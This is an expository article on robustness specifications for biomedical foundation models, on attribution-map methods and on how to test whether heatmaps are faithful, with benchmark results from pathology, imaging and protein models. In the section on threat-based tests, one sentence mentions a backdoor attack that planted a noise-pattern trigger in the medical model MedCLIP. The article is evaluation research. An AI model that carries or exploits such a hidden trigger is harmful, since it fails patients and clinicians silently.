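# Robustness specifications for biomedical foundation models and tests of whether their attributions are reasonable

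## Biomedical foundation models and attribution maps

A biomedical foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on broad biomedical data, such as scans, tissue slides or clinical notes, and then adapted to many tasks. An attribution map gives each part of one input (a pixel, a voxel, a time point in a heart trace, a word) a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the model's output. On an image, the scores usually appear as a coloured overlay, so people also call the map a heatmap or saliency map.

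A biomedical foundation model may fail at a hospital whose data differ from the training data. One proposed remedy is a robustness specification, which lists the conditions under which developers must test the model for one named task. The model's attribution map may also misrepresent what the model did, even when the output is correct and the map looks sensible to a doctor.

### One model, many tasks

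Specialists' labels are expensive, so most pretraining doesn't use them. In one common scheme, developers hide parts of an image and train the network to reconstruct them. In another, they train it on images with captions so that each image and its caption get similar internal representations. Both methods produce an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers (an embedding) that other programs can use. The training sets can be very large. Virchow, a model for tissue slides, learned from 2 billion image tiles cut from 1.5 million slides, according to the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025).

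There are several ways to get from the encoder to a clinical task, and they differ mainly in how much of the network changes.

- **A small classifier on a frozen encoder.** The developers leave the encoder's weights alone and train a linear classifier on its embeddings (a "linear probe"). If a linear boundary is too simple for the task, they train a small network instead. This is the usual arrangement in pathology, where one slide yields thousands of tiles and the small network has to combine them into a single answer.
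- **Fine-tuning.** Full fine-tuning updates every weight. It typically performs best, but it needs more computing and enough labelled data to avoid overfitting. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the popular cheap version: the original weight matrix stays fixed, and training only adjusts a correction to it, built as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a correction of rank 8, that means 16,000 trainable numbers in place of a million. Adapters are a similar economy, small trainable modules placed between frozen layers.
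- **Prompting.** No weights change at all. The user writes an instruction such as "Find tumors in this MRI", perhaps with a few worked examples. This only works for models that accept text, which include vision-language models (models that take images and text and answer in text).

Different teams can build a tumour classifier, a survival predictor and a report writer from the same pretrained weights. Good results for one of these systems provide little evidence about the others. An attribution map is similarly limited, because it explains one output of one adapted system. Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder itself, so the adapted system no longer contains the encoder that others tested.

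Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, give this versatility as one of two reasons foundation models are harder to test than earlier predictive algorithms. Users can steer the model with prompts, connect it to tools and feed it new documents, so its behaviour keeps changing after development. The other reason is distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differ from the training data. Some shifts have routine causes. Laboratories use slightly different staining protocols and different scanners, so tissue slides from two centres differ in colour. MRI machines from different vendors, or with different acquisition settings, produce different images of the same anatomy. Patient populations and the ways a disease presents also vary, and someone may crop an image or delete a line of a note. A model with many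 uses is exposed to more of these shifts, in more combinations, than a model with one use.

### How attribution methods compute their scores

Here $f(x)$ is the output under study, such as the model's score for "pneumonia", $x_i$ is one part of the input, and $R_i$ is the attribution score for that part.

The simplest method uses the **gradient**, $R_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the output would change if pixel $i$ changed very slightly. It requires one backward pass through the network. Its main weakness is saturation, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a one-variable model, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 accounts for the output's entire rise from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034 because the curve is nearly flat there.

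Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

Some versions average the absolute values instead, which changes the map because positive and negative gradients no longer cancel. The map also depends on the settings. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, trained a network to answer questions about computer-drawn scenes ("What material is the tiny cyan sphere?"), so that they knew which object each answer depended on. SmoothGrad did best with 300 samples and a noise level of 0.05. With settings in the range its inventors had suggested (noise of at least 0.10, no more than 100 samples), the share of the score on the right object fell by at least 0.10, and SmoothGrad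 lost most of its advantage over the plain gradient. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) accordingly advises researchers to report the noise level and number of samples, and to check that the maps stay stable across sites.

**Input times gradient** multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, $R_i = x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. This estimates the pixel's contribution compared with a value of zero, so a pixel that is already zero scores zero however the model uses it. Whether zero is a sensible comparison depends on the data. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that a zero voxel in brain MRI means non-brain tissue or an acquisition artefact, which is not a neutral substitute for brain tissue.

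**Integrated gradients** makes the comparison explicit. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the saturated example the method returns 0.993, as it should. However, the method does not determine which baseline to use, and the scores depend on that choice. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each variable a score of 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first variable 0 and the second 1. Both results are correct, but they explain the change in $f$ from different starting points. The effect can be large on real networks. In the experiment by Arras and colleagues,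 integrated gradients put 27% of its score on the right object with a black baseline and 71% with a baseline of the average colour.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** starts from the output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit hands its share $R_j$ to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k z_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

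Here $z_i$ is a unit's activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$. Apart from bias terms, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. LRP is a family of rules. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to keep the denominator away from zero, and another common rule counts only positive contributions. The choice of rule matters about as much as the choice of baseline above. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive values and block negative ones) without bias terms, the epsilon rule gives the same answer as input times gradient. Guided backpropagation, a related method that appears in many comparisons, is the ordinary gradient calculation with negative signals discarded at every ReLU.

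**Grad-CAM** stops before it reaches the pixels. It belongs to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and produce a stack of coarse feature maps $A^k$ in their last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the output over each feature map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds the maps up with those weights, and discards negative values:

$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

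It then enlarges the result to the size of the image. This enlargement produces the smooth blobs familiar from radiology papers, and the blobs cannot show finer detail than the feature maps contain.

Many newer foundation models are transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch draw on every other. The **attention weights** record how much each patch draws on each of the rest. Plotting them is an obvious idea and takes almost no computation, but by the upper layers every patch already carries a mixture of information from the whole image. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed **attention rollout** to correct for this. For each layer, the method averages the attention matrix $W$ over its parallel heads and mixes it with the identity matrix, $A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$, because each layer also passes its input straight through. Multiplying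 these matrices from the first layer to the last gives an estimate of how much information from each original patch or word reaches the last layer.

They tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. The rank correlation between the scores and the effect of blanking out each word in turn was 0.29 for raw attention in the final layer and 0.71 for rollout, a big improvement, though on an easy case. On a larger model that classified the sentiment of sentences, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

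Rollout is also not specific to a class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) explains. This matters for diagnosis because a model that scores one X-ray for both pneumonia and a fracture yields a single rollout map for the two. Models that generate text add another complication, because each word can draw only on what came before it, and this alone gives the earliest items extra attention.

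**Occlusion** covers a patch $p$ of the input with a neutral value and records the drop in output, $R_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } p)$. It needs no access to the model's internals. RISE, a variant, covers many random areas at once and averages the results. Occlusion is the most direct of the methods, but a scan with a grey square on it resembles nothing in the training data, so the model may react to the square itself. Covering one patch at a time also misses redundancy. If either of two lesions is enough for the diagnosis, covering one changes little, and both get low scores.

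### Scoring a map against a known region

When the correct region of an image is known, because an expert outlined it or the researchers built the task that way, three measures of how well an attribution map agrees with it are common. *Relevance mass accuracy*, which Arras and colleagues introduced, is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the region, after a step that makes all scores positive. In the *pointing game*, a map is correct if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region. For *intersection over union*, researchers turn the map into a shape, usually by keeping the pixels above a threshold, and divide the area that the shape and the region share by the area that they cover together.

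None of these numbers means much without its chance level. Take an image of 10 by 10 pixels with a correct region of 10 pixels:

| Map | Relevance mass accuracy | Pointing game | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score everywhere | 0.10 | 10% chance of a hit | 0.10 (a box around the whole image) |
| 30% of the score inside; 3 of the top 10 pixels inside, the very highest outside | 0.30 | miss | 0.18 (3 shared pixels out of 17, keeping the top 10) |
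| All of the score on one pixel inside | 1.00 | hit | 0.10 |

An accuracy of 0.30 is three times what an uninformative map would get. If the region covered 30 of the 100 pixels, an uninformative map would also score 0.30. Intersection over union rewards a map for filling the region, so a map confined to one correct pixel does no better than a box around everything, as the last row shows. That low score is misleading if the model really did use only that part of the region. In the pointing game, always pointing at the centre scores well when the object of interest tends to sit in the middle of the picture, so a map should be compared with that strategy rather than with a random pixel.

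All three also assume that the model used the correct region. Arras and colleagues could defend this assumption for their drawn scenes, where the background held no information. For hospital images, it is often unclear whether the model used the correct region.

### Contradictory maps

With this many methods, and several settings for each, some disagreement is likely. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. By conflict they meant different top features, a different order, or opposite signs. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists in an online study and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants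 either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The interviewees worked in technology and finance, so the percentages may not carry over to hospitals, but there is little sign that medicine had a better way to resolve such conflicts. In *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023) reported that brain imaging had no agreed way to validate these explanations.

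Sarpong and Commey argue that methods with different baselines or rules answer different questions, so it usually makes no sense to ask which one is correct. This seems mathematically right, and the $x_1 x_2$ example supports it. But it is less helpful to a doctor or a neuroscientist, who reads the map as a statement about what the model relied on. Siegel and colleagues applied several methods to one model that estimates age from brain scans. In some maps, the model appeared to rely more on the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled spaces) in people with multiple sclerosis than in healthy people, and in others it appeared to rely on them less. These maps cannot all be right if they are read as statements about what the model relied on.

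Inspecting an attribution map more closely does not reveal whether it is correct, because a viewer can only compare it with what they already expect of the disease, and the model may have used something else. For example, if the model had learned to recognise the scanner, a correct map would highlight traces of the scanner and look like a mistake. A map that marked the diseased tissue would then be false, even though viewers would find it convincing.

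## What a robustness specification is and what it has to contain

A model's outputs are easier to check than its attribution maps, because testers can compare an output with a known diagnosis. Even so, developers often publish little evidence that the outputs hold up when conditions change. Xian and colleagues, writing in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2025, went through more than 50 biomedical foundation models and noted which robustness tests the developers had reported:

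| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Consistent performance across several datasets | 33.3% |
| Tests on data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Tests on shifted data | 5.9% |
| Tests on synthetic data | 3.9% |

The percentages fit a sample of 51 models. If that was the sample size, developers tested only five models on data from external sites, three on shifted data and two on synthetic data.

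Consistent performance across datasets is the most common evidence of robustness, but it is weak because, as Xian and colleagues point out, the relationship between the datasets is usually unknown. If two public collections of chest X-rays come from similar hospitals with the same make of machine, a steady score is no evidence about other machines. If the second collection has worse images but easier cases, the two effects can cancel out, leaving the score level even though the model handles bad images poorly. One of the collections may also overlap with the pretraining data. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, could not rule this out for some of the models they tested, because the developers had only partly disclosed their training data.

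### Realistic faults and mathematical limits

Xian and colleagues propose that developers write down in advance the conditions a model has to withstand. Each realistic condition that could make the model worse at its task is called a priority, and the priorities for one task form its robustness specification. The specification centers on the degradation mechanism (what goes wrong with the data) and the performance measure that needs protection. For a model that drafts MRI reports, the mechanism might be a patient moving during the scan, and the measure might be the share of findings reported correctly. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers with limited time concentrate on the most important scenarios.

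Much robustness research in machine learning uses threat-based tests instead. The tester sets a limit $\varepsilon$ and searches for a modified input $x'$, no further than $\varepsilon$ from the original $x$, that makes the model fail. For text, the usual distance is edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into the other. For images it is often Euclidean distance:

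$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2} < \varepsilon$$

Xian and colleagues compare threat-based and priority-based tests on two models. For a model that reads patients' health records, the threat-based test allows any change to the text within the edit-distance limit, while the priority-based test misspells medical terms or substitutes one for another. For a brain MRI model, the threat-based test allows any change to the pixels within the Euclidean limit, while the priority-based test uses common distortions of the brain and common imaging artefacts.

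They object to threat-based tests mainly because nothing guarantees that the modified inputs resemble anything a hospital would see. Distance is also a poor guide to medical importance. In an MRI slice of 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, making every pixel 0.05 brighter changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × 256 = 12.8. Erasing a lesion of 24 by 24 pixels, with each pixel changing by 0.5, changes it by 0.5 × 24 = 12. A limit of 12.5 would therefore admit the slice with the missing lesion, for which the model ought to change its answer, and exclude the harmless change in brightness. Text has the same problem. Changing "hypertension" to "hypotension", the opposite condition, takes two single-character edits, while changing "acetaminophen" to "paracetamol", the same drug, takes nine.

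Threat-based tests offer a mathematical guarantee that the model does not fail within a given distance. A priority-based test shows only how the model did on the artefacts that the testers tried. Xian and colleagues expect each priority to yield a few quantitative tests "with guarantees", but this seems optimistic, and they don't explain where the guarantees would come from. They also say that the two approaches overlap and that developers can use both. Using both is sensible where someone might attack the model on purpose. One attack they cite planted a hidden trigger in MedCLIP, a medical image-text model, so that a particular noise pattern made it fail. Testing for a list of ordinary scanner faults would be unlikely to reveal that trigger.

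### The two example specifications

Xian and colleagues wrote two specifications as examples. One is for a chatbot that helps patients request over-the-counter medicines, and the other is for a copilot that drafts radiology reports from MRI scans. The chatbot has nine entries and the copilot ten, which fall into roughly five groups:

| | Pharmacy chatbot | MRI report copilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | Up to 12 turns; paraphrases and typos | Up to 15 turns, comparing up to five images; paraphrases and typos |
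| **Medical knowledge** | Specialist vocabulary and major vendors' products; drug combinations, doses and limits; interactions and patient history | Specialist vocabulary; spatial relations in the body; the order in which signs of disease appear |
| **Setting and equipment** | Stock and provider preference | Scanners from the top four vendors; acquisition mode, contrast, cropping, resolution; major organs and body sections |
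| **Poor or missing input** | Partly missing patient information (may refuse) | Common artefacts (may refuse if image quality is too low) |
| **Requests out of scope** | Prescription drugs (must refuse); off-topic requests; non-existent drugs | Images that don't look like human anatomy (may refuse); off-topic requests; non-MRI images |

These lists mix capability tests with robustness tests, which does no harm in a checklist. Several of the entries are not distribution shifts in any ordinary sense. Knowing the vocabulary, for example, is a basic capability, and a model without it would fail on clean data too.

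A bigger gap is that the examples give conditions to test but no measures. A tester given "Paraphrases and typos in the instruction prompt" wouldn't know how many paraphrases to try, what to score or how large a drop is acceptable. The article's supplement helps with the scoring by distinguishing three ways to summarise results: an overall figure, a comparison between subgroups, and the worst case. For diagnostic support, it recommends measuring the gap between groups of patients or the accuracy in the worst-off group. For reports on images, it suggests measures such as RadGraph F1, which compares the findings and their relations in the model's report with those in a reference report.

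Whether a model passes can depend on how its results are summarized. Suppose a copilot gets 90% of findings right on scans from three vendors and 70% on scans from a fourth, which supplies 5% of the test set. The overall figure is 89%, which looks fine, but a hospital that uses the fourth vendor's scanner should expect about 70%.

A usable version of the copilot's entry on scanner vendors might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

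- **Condition:** the scan comes from any of four named vendors.
- **Test data:** 300 scans per vendor, with a similar mix of diagnoses, from hospitals that supplied no training data.
- **Measure:** RadGraph F1 against the radiologist's report.
- **Pass mark:** the worst vendor scores no more than 0.03 below the average of the four.
- **Refusals:** the copilot may refuse at most 2% of scans that a radiologist considers readable.

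The last line matters because both examples let the model refuse some tasks. Without a limit on refusals, a model could do well by refusing every difficult task.

Neither specification has an entry on attributions, so the copilot could pass all ten of its tests and still show the radiologist a misleading heatmap. Others had already thought of testing explanations. A checklist in *Foundation Models in Biomedical Imaging* (2025) includes tests on shifted data and, as a separate item, evidence that explanation methods are faithful and robust.

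### PathoROB and differences between hospitals

Several research groups have built tests that could serve as entries in a specification, although most were not working from Xian and colleagues' proposal. PathoROB, probably the most widely used, covers one mechanism, a change of medical centre, for models that read tissue slides. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. The team collected about 100,000 image patches from 34 centres, covering 28 biological classes, in sets that balanced the classes across centres. They then ran the patches through 20 foundation models and examined the embeddings.

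All 20 models had robustness problems. A linear classifier could identify a patch's hospital from its embedding with 88–98% accuracy, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that took part in the study. In one example, a model had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, and it confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

An embedding can contain traces of the hospital without harm if the disease influences it more strongly. The *robustness index* measures which of the two dominates. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) introduced the first version in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. For every patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, and divided the number of neighbours of the same biological class by the number from the same hospital. Of the ten models they tested,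 only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. When a nearest-neighbour classifier built on Phikon-v2 misclassified a patch, the closest neighbours of the wrong class came from the patch's own hospital more than 95% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

PathoROB uses a revised formula, which only counts the neighbours that can distinguish the two influences:

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

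$SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and $OS$ is the number with another class from the same centre. Say a tumour patch has 11 close neighbours: six tumour patches from its own hospital, three tumour patches from elsewhere, and two normal patches from its own hospital. The first six share both its class and its centre, so they count towards neither number, and the index is 3/(3+2) = 0.6. (The older formula would give 9/8, or about 1.1.) The real index pools these counts over all patches. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in the preprint scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Performance still dropped across centres after the slide colours were standardised and the embeddings were corrected for centre differences.

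Grisi and colleagues found a serious weakness in the revised index. A patch only contributes if at least one of its close neighbours is of an informative kind, and many patches have none. On Camelyon, a set of lymph node patches that is part of PathoROB, the index looks at 11 neighbours, while the first informative one typically appears at about rank 149. As a result, only 10–46% of the patches counted, depending on the model, so models were effectively sitting different tests. Their alternative gives every patch a score by comparing average distances:

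$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

Here $d_{SO}$ is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centres, and $d_{OS}$ is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same centre. A negative score means that $d_{OS}$ is smaller than $d_{SO}$, so the hospital affects the patch's representation more than the biology does. The new measure ranks models almost exactly as the old one does on Camelyon (rank correlation 0.95), but it also shows how many patches score poorly, which an average hides. Even for Virchow2, 12.9% of patches had a score of zero or below, and for Hibou-L, the worst model, 99.3% did.

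Both measures describe an encoder, whereas a specification is supposed to protect performance at a task. The measures seem to track that performance fairly well. When Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly correlated, models with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy on hospitals that appeared in the training data (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three datasets). For unseen hospitals, the correlations with Grisi and colleagues' own measure fell to between 0.64 and 0.85.

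Results on particular tasks can also be better than the index suggests. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) describes controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft tissue tumours with seven AI models. Some of the foundation models performed well despite the variation, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, while the older Phikon reached only 0.63. The fine-tuning used no data from the five Camelyon hospitals, so the models had not simply memorised those hospitals. Performance on other benchmarks also mostly improved, with the average correlation between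 predicted and measured gene expression rising from 0.398 to 0.411.

The paper reports "no observed trade-off", which is true of the overall averages, but its tables show that calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) got worse for five of the ten models. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index is a proxy and doesn't directly measure robustness at a task such as predicting survival. They released two models that others can check, but left out the details needed to repeat the procedure.

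### Image faults, reworded questions and damaged protein data

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that is a close counterpart to the copilot's entries on acquisition and artefacts. It simulates 40 kinds of image fault across eight types of imaging. Twelve are general, such as noise, blur and rotation, and the other 28 are specific to medicine, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans or acoustic shadows in ultrasound. Cui, Huang and colleagues tested five vision-language models and two segmentation models, which outline a lesion or organ.

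The benchmark sets the severity of each fault by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, where 1 means identical. The mildest level had a similarity of 0.90–0.98 and the most severe 0.50–0.59. The benchmark therefore combines the two approaches, using realistic kinds of fault but setting their size with a mathematical measure. This allows a fair comparison between blur and noise, but a developer would need data from real scanners to know which severities a hospital should expect.

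Of the 15 faults that did most damage to segmentation, nine were specific to medicine, so a generic list of image corruptions would have missed much of the problem. The results for the vision-language models depended heavily on the task:

- **Locating a finding in the image.** MedGemma fell from 65.4% correct to 22.3%, and MedGemma-1.5 from 69.2% to 29.0%.
- **Answering questions about the image.** Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on clean images, 67.0%, and lost 36.1 points. The other models lost less than 8.
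- **Writing captions.** Every model lost less than 0.02 on BLEU, a score for overlap in wording with a reference text.

The caption result may be less reassuring than it looks, because BLEU compares wording and would barely change if a caption put a tumour in the left lung instead of the right. This is a good reason for a specification to name the measure it uses.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the method of fine-tuning largely determines robustness, and that LoRA, a low-rank method that needs less compute, loses nearly twice as much performance as full fine-tuning. Their detailed results are less clear. Under general faults, LoRA lost 0.051 of overlap with the correct outline in SAM-Med2D, against 0.019 for full fine-tuning. In MedSAM, the other segmentation model, the losses were nearly the same, at 0.025 and 0.021. They used only LoRA for locating findings, so the large drops there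 could just as well reflect the difficulty of the task. The safe conclusion is that developers need to repeat the tests each time they adapt a model.

*BioPulse-QA* (2026) provides a small test for the chatbot's entry on paraphrases and typos, using questions about drug labels. Typos did not change the scores of four language models. After paraphrasing, GPT-o1 fell from 0.91 to 0.825 on F1, a measure of answer accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, while the other three improved slightly. On questions about clinical guidelines, paraphrasing raised the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.65 to 0.80. It is hard to see why rewording would help that much, so some of these changes are probably noise or an effect of the particular wording. A specification should therefore fix the number of questions and paraphrases as well as the pass mark.

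*Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust* (Duan and Zhang, ICML 2026) reports 2,128 experiments on seven datasets and 11 biological models, most of which work with proteins. Some of the faults tested came from the laboratory, such as noise in atom positions or missing parts of a protein. Others came from software choices, such as how close two parts must be before the program treats them as connected.

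GearNet, which predicts what a protein does from its structure, lost 6–15% accuracy under the laboratory faults, while BLAST, a much older tool that compares sequences, stayed nearly flat. The comparison favors BLAST because it doesn't use atom positions, so noise in them can't affect it. GearNet's sensitivity to how it connects the parts of a protein is more worrying. When the researchers changed those connections by only 1%, its worst-case score fell from 0.7 to 0.1.

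The models also had different weaknesses. Mislabelled protein parts made ESM-3 collapse but left ProNet stable, while severe noise in the atom positions broke both. CryoDRGN, which reconstructs molecules from electron microscope images, withstood an adversarial attack with no loss of resolution (3.5 ångströms before and after), but shifting the images sideways worsened the resolution to 7.2 ångströms at medium severity and 64.7 at the highest. Duan and Zhang's description of it as surprisingly robust therefore holds for only some faults. These differences support Xian and colleagues' view that tests should depend on the task, and suggest that they should also depend on the type of model.

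A chain of models needs its own tests in addition to tests of each model. In an antibody design pipeline, AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were consistently high, but the binding energies calculated by the next program varied widely. Xian and colleagues similarly advise that systems with several components may need a separate specification for each, with attention to how failures spread between them.

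### Objections to the proposal

A list can omit the fault that matters. For example, a model meant to detect mutations in the gene BRAF from tissue slides might instead learn to recognise microsatellite instability, a different tumour property that often occurs alongside these mutations (ICT&health, *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts*, covering a 2026 study). Such a model could pass every test in PathoROB, because microsatellite instability is real biology and doesn't depend on the hospital or scanner. It would fail on patients who have only one of the two, but a tester would discover this only if they thought to test those patients separately. Grisi and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, because it needs a label for each confounder and can't find one that nobody has specified.

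Xian and colleagues argue that covering the commonly anticipated faults is enough, since testing every possible interaction would take too many resources. They also want developers to update specifications as risks change and to connect them to incident reports so that users can report failures, which should improve the lists of faults over time. But an incident report arrives after the model has failed in use and possibly harmed a patient. For high-risk tasks, it seems better to also do an open-ended search for faults before deployment, such as by running threat-based tests or looking closely at the cases where a model does worst.

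Someone must also choose a specification's priorities, and that choice affects who is protected. The copilot example covers only the top four scanner vendors, so it offers no assurance to a hospital that uses another vendor's scanners. Legal texts such as the EU AI Act require robustness but do not settle such details. Xian and colleagues argue that specifications should seek endorsement from the research community, take account of permitted tasks and user characteristics, and involve the people the system affects.

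Clinicians can help with this. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that models with similar benchmark scores reacted very differently to five stress tests, and that its researchers then used structured input from clinicians to work out what six medical benchmarks really measure. But Xian and colleagues do not explain who decides when clinicians, developers and patients disagree. Consensus also tends to favour common situations, so rare equipment and small groups of patients would probably be added to the specification last.

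Finally, developers can train their models to pass the listed tests. Xian and colleagues mostly treat this as a benefit and suggest using robustness tests to choose training methods and model architectures. That is reasonable if the tests closely match real use, because a hospital with scanners from four vendors wants a model trained to handle all of them. It becomes a problem when developers optimise for a test that is only a proxy for real use. Developers already have an incentive to optimise for PathoROB scores, which BIFOLD reports they now publish for new models. One of these developers, Aignostics, helped to build the benchmark and used it to demonstrate the robustness of its own model, Atlas 2.

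*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes an openly documented method for making pathology encoders less sensitive to differences in stain and scanner. Its developers trained seven models on images of matching tissue under different scanners and stains, and used PathoROB to decide which version of each model to keep. The PathoROB index was therefore part of the selection, so they describe its rise of 0.048 to 0.366 as "not an independent finding".

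Results on benchmarks that played no part in that choice were mixed. Average scores for predicting gene expression and for classifying whole slides improved for all seven models, so the developers had not improved the index alone. However, calibration error rose for four models. Scores on one set of images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In this collection the hospital is often a clue to the type of cancer, so the models may have scored lower because they had stopped using that shortcut. They may also have lost useful biological information, and the experiments cannot show which explanation is correct.

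## What it means for an attribution to be reasonable

An attribution map looks like a direct way to find out whether a model relies on the disease or on traces of the hospital. This only works if the map is right, and people mean at least four different things by that:

| Requirement | What the map has to agree with |
|---|---|
| **Faithfulness** | What the model computes from the input |
| **Plausibility** | What experts or the medical literature expect |
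| **Association with the target** | The data: every feature marked as important must have a statistical association with the quantity the model predicts |
| **Stability** | Other maps of nearly the same case, such as the same scan with a little more noise |

Much later work takes the terms faithfulness and plausibility from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

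Testing faithfulness requires a more precise definition. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) split it into two conditions. First, the scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how altering the input changes the model's output. Second, the altered input must be of a kind included in its training data, because otherwise the change in output may only reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. For example, if an attribution map gives a lesion a score of 0.4, removing the lesion should lower the output by about 0.4, and the edited scan should still look like a scan. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the many tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

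### Maps that meet one requirement and fail another

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, copying the methods of several published systems. The positive and negative X-rays came from different collections. Saliency maps often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters or tokens that mark left or right on an X-ray, and these differed in style between the collections.

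To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative film. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose with the marker typical of positive films and fell with the other. The change was significantly larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. So the maps were faithful on this point, and the markers were associated with the label in the training data. But the maps weren't plausible, because radiologists don't use a letter in the corner of a film to diagnose a lung infection.

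An attribution map can also be plausible, stable and associated with the disease but unrelated to the model. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, including Mount Sinai in New York (34.2%) and the US National Institutes of Health's clinical centre (1.2%). When they ranked the X-rays by the hospital's pneumonia rate alone, they got an AUC of 0.861, meaning that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranked above a random one without it about 86% of the time.

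Suppose someone illustrated that ranking with heatmaps of the cloudy areas in each lung. Radiologists would approve of the maps because cloudy lungs are associated with pneumonia, and the maps could be perfectly stable. But they would be completely unfaithful, because the ranking doesn't use the image.

Real networks can come close to this. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital a film came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. The metal token that radiographers place in the corner was a strong clue, but not a necessary one. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. If a pneumonia model used these traces of the hospital, a faithful map could cover the lungs, and a radiologist would probably take that as a good sign.

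An attribution map shows where the model found its information but not what the information was. *Signal or noise?* describes this problem in networks that read heart traces (ECGs). If the map highlights the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat, the network may have used the wave's height, shape or timing.

Stability is the easiest requirement for a useless map to meet, since a map that marks the same two ovals for every patient is perfectly stable. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends checking stability first. But when the researchers compared two methods related to Grad-CAM on synthetic mammograms with known lesions, they concluded that a method can be consistent and still locate the lesion poorly. The maps could also be unstable, shifting noticeably when the researchers changed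 the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed level.

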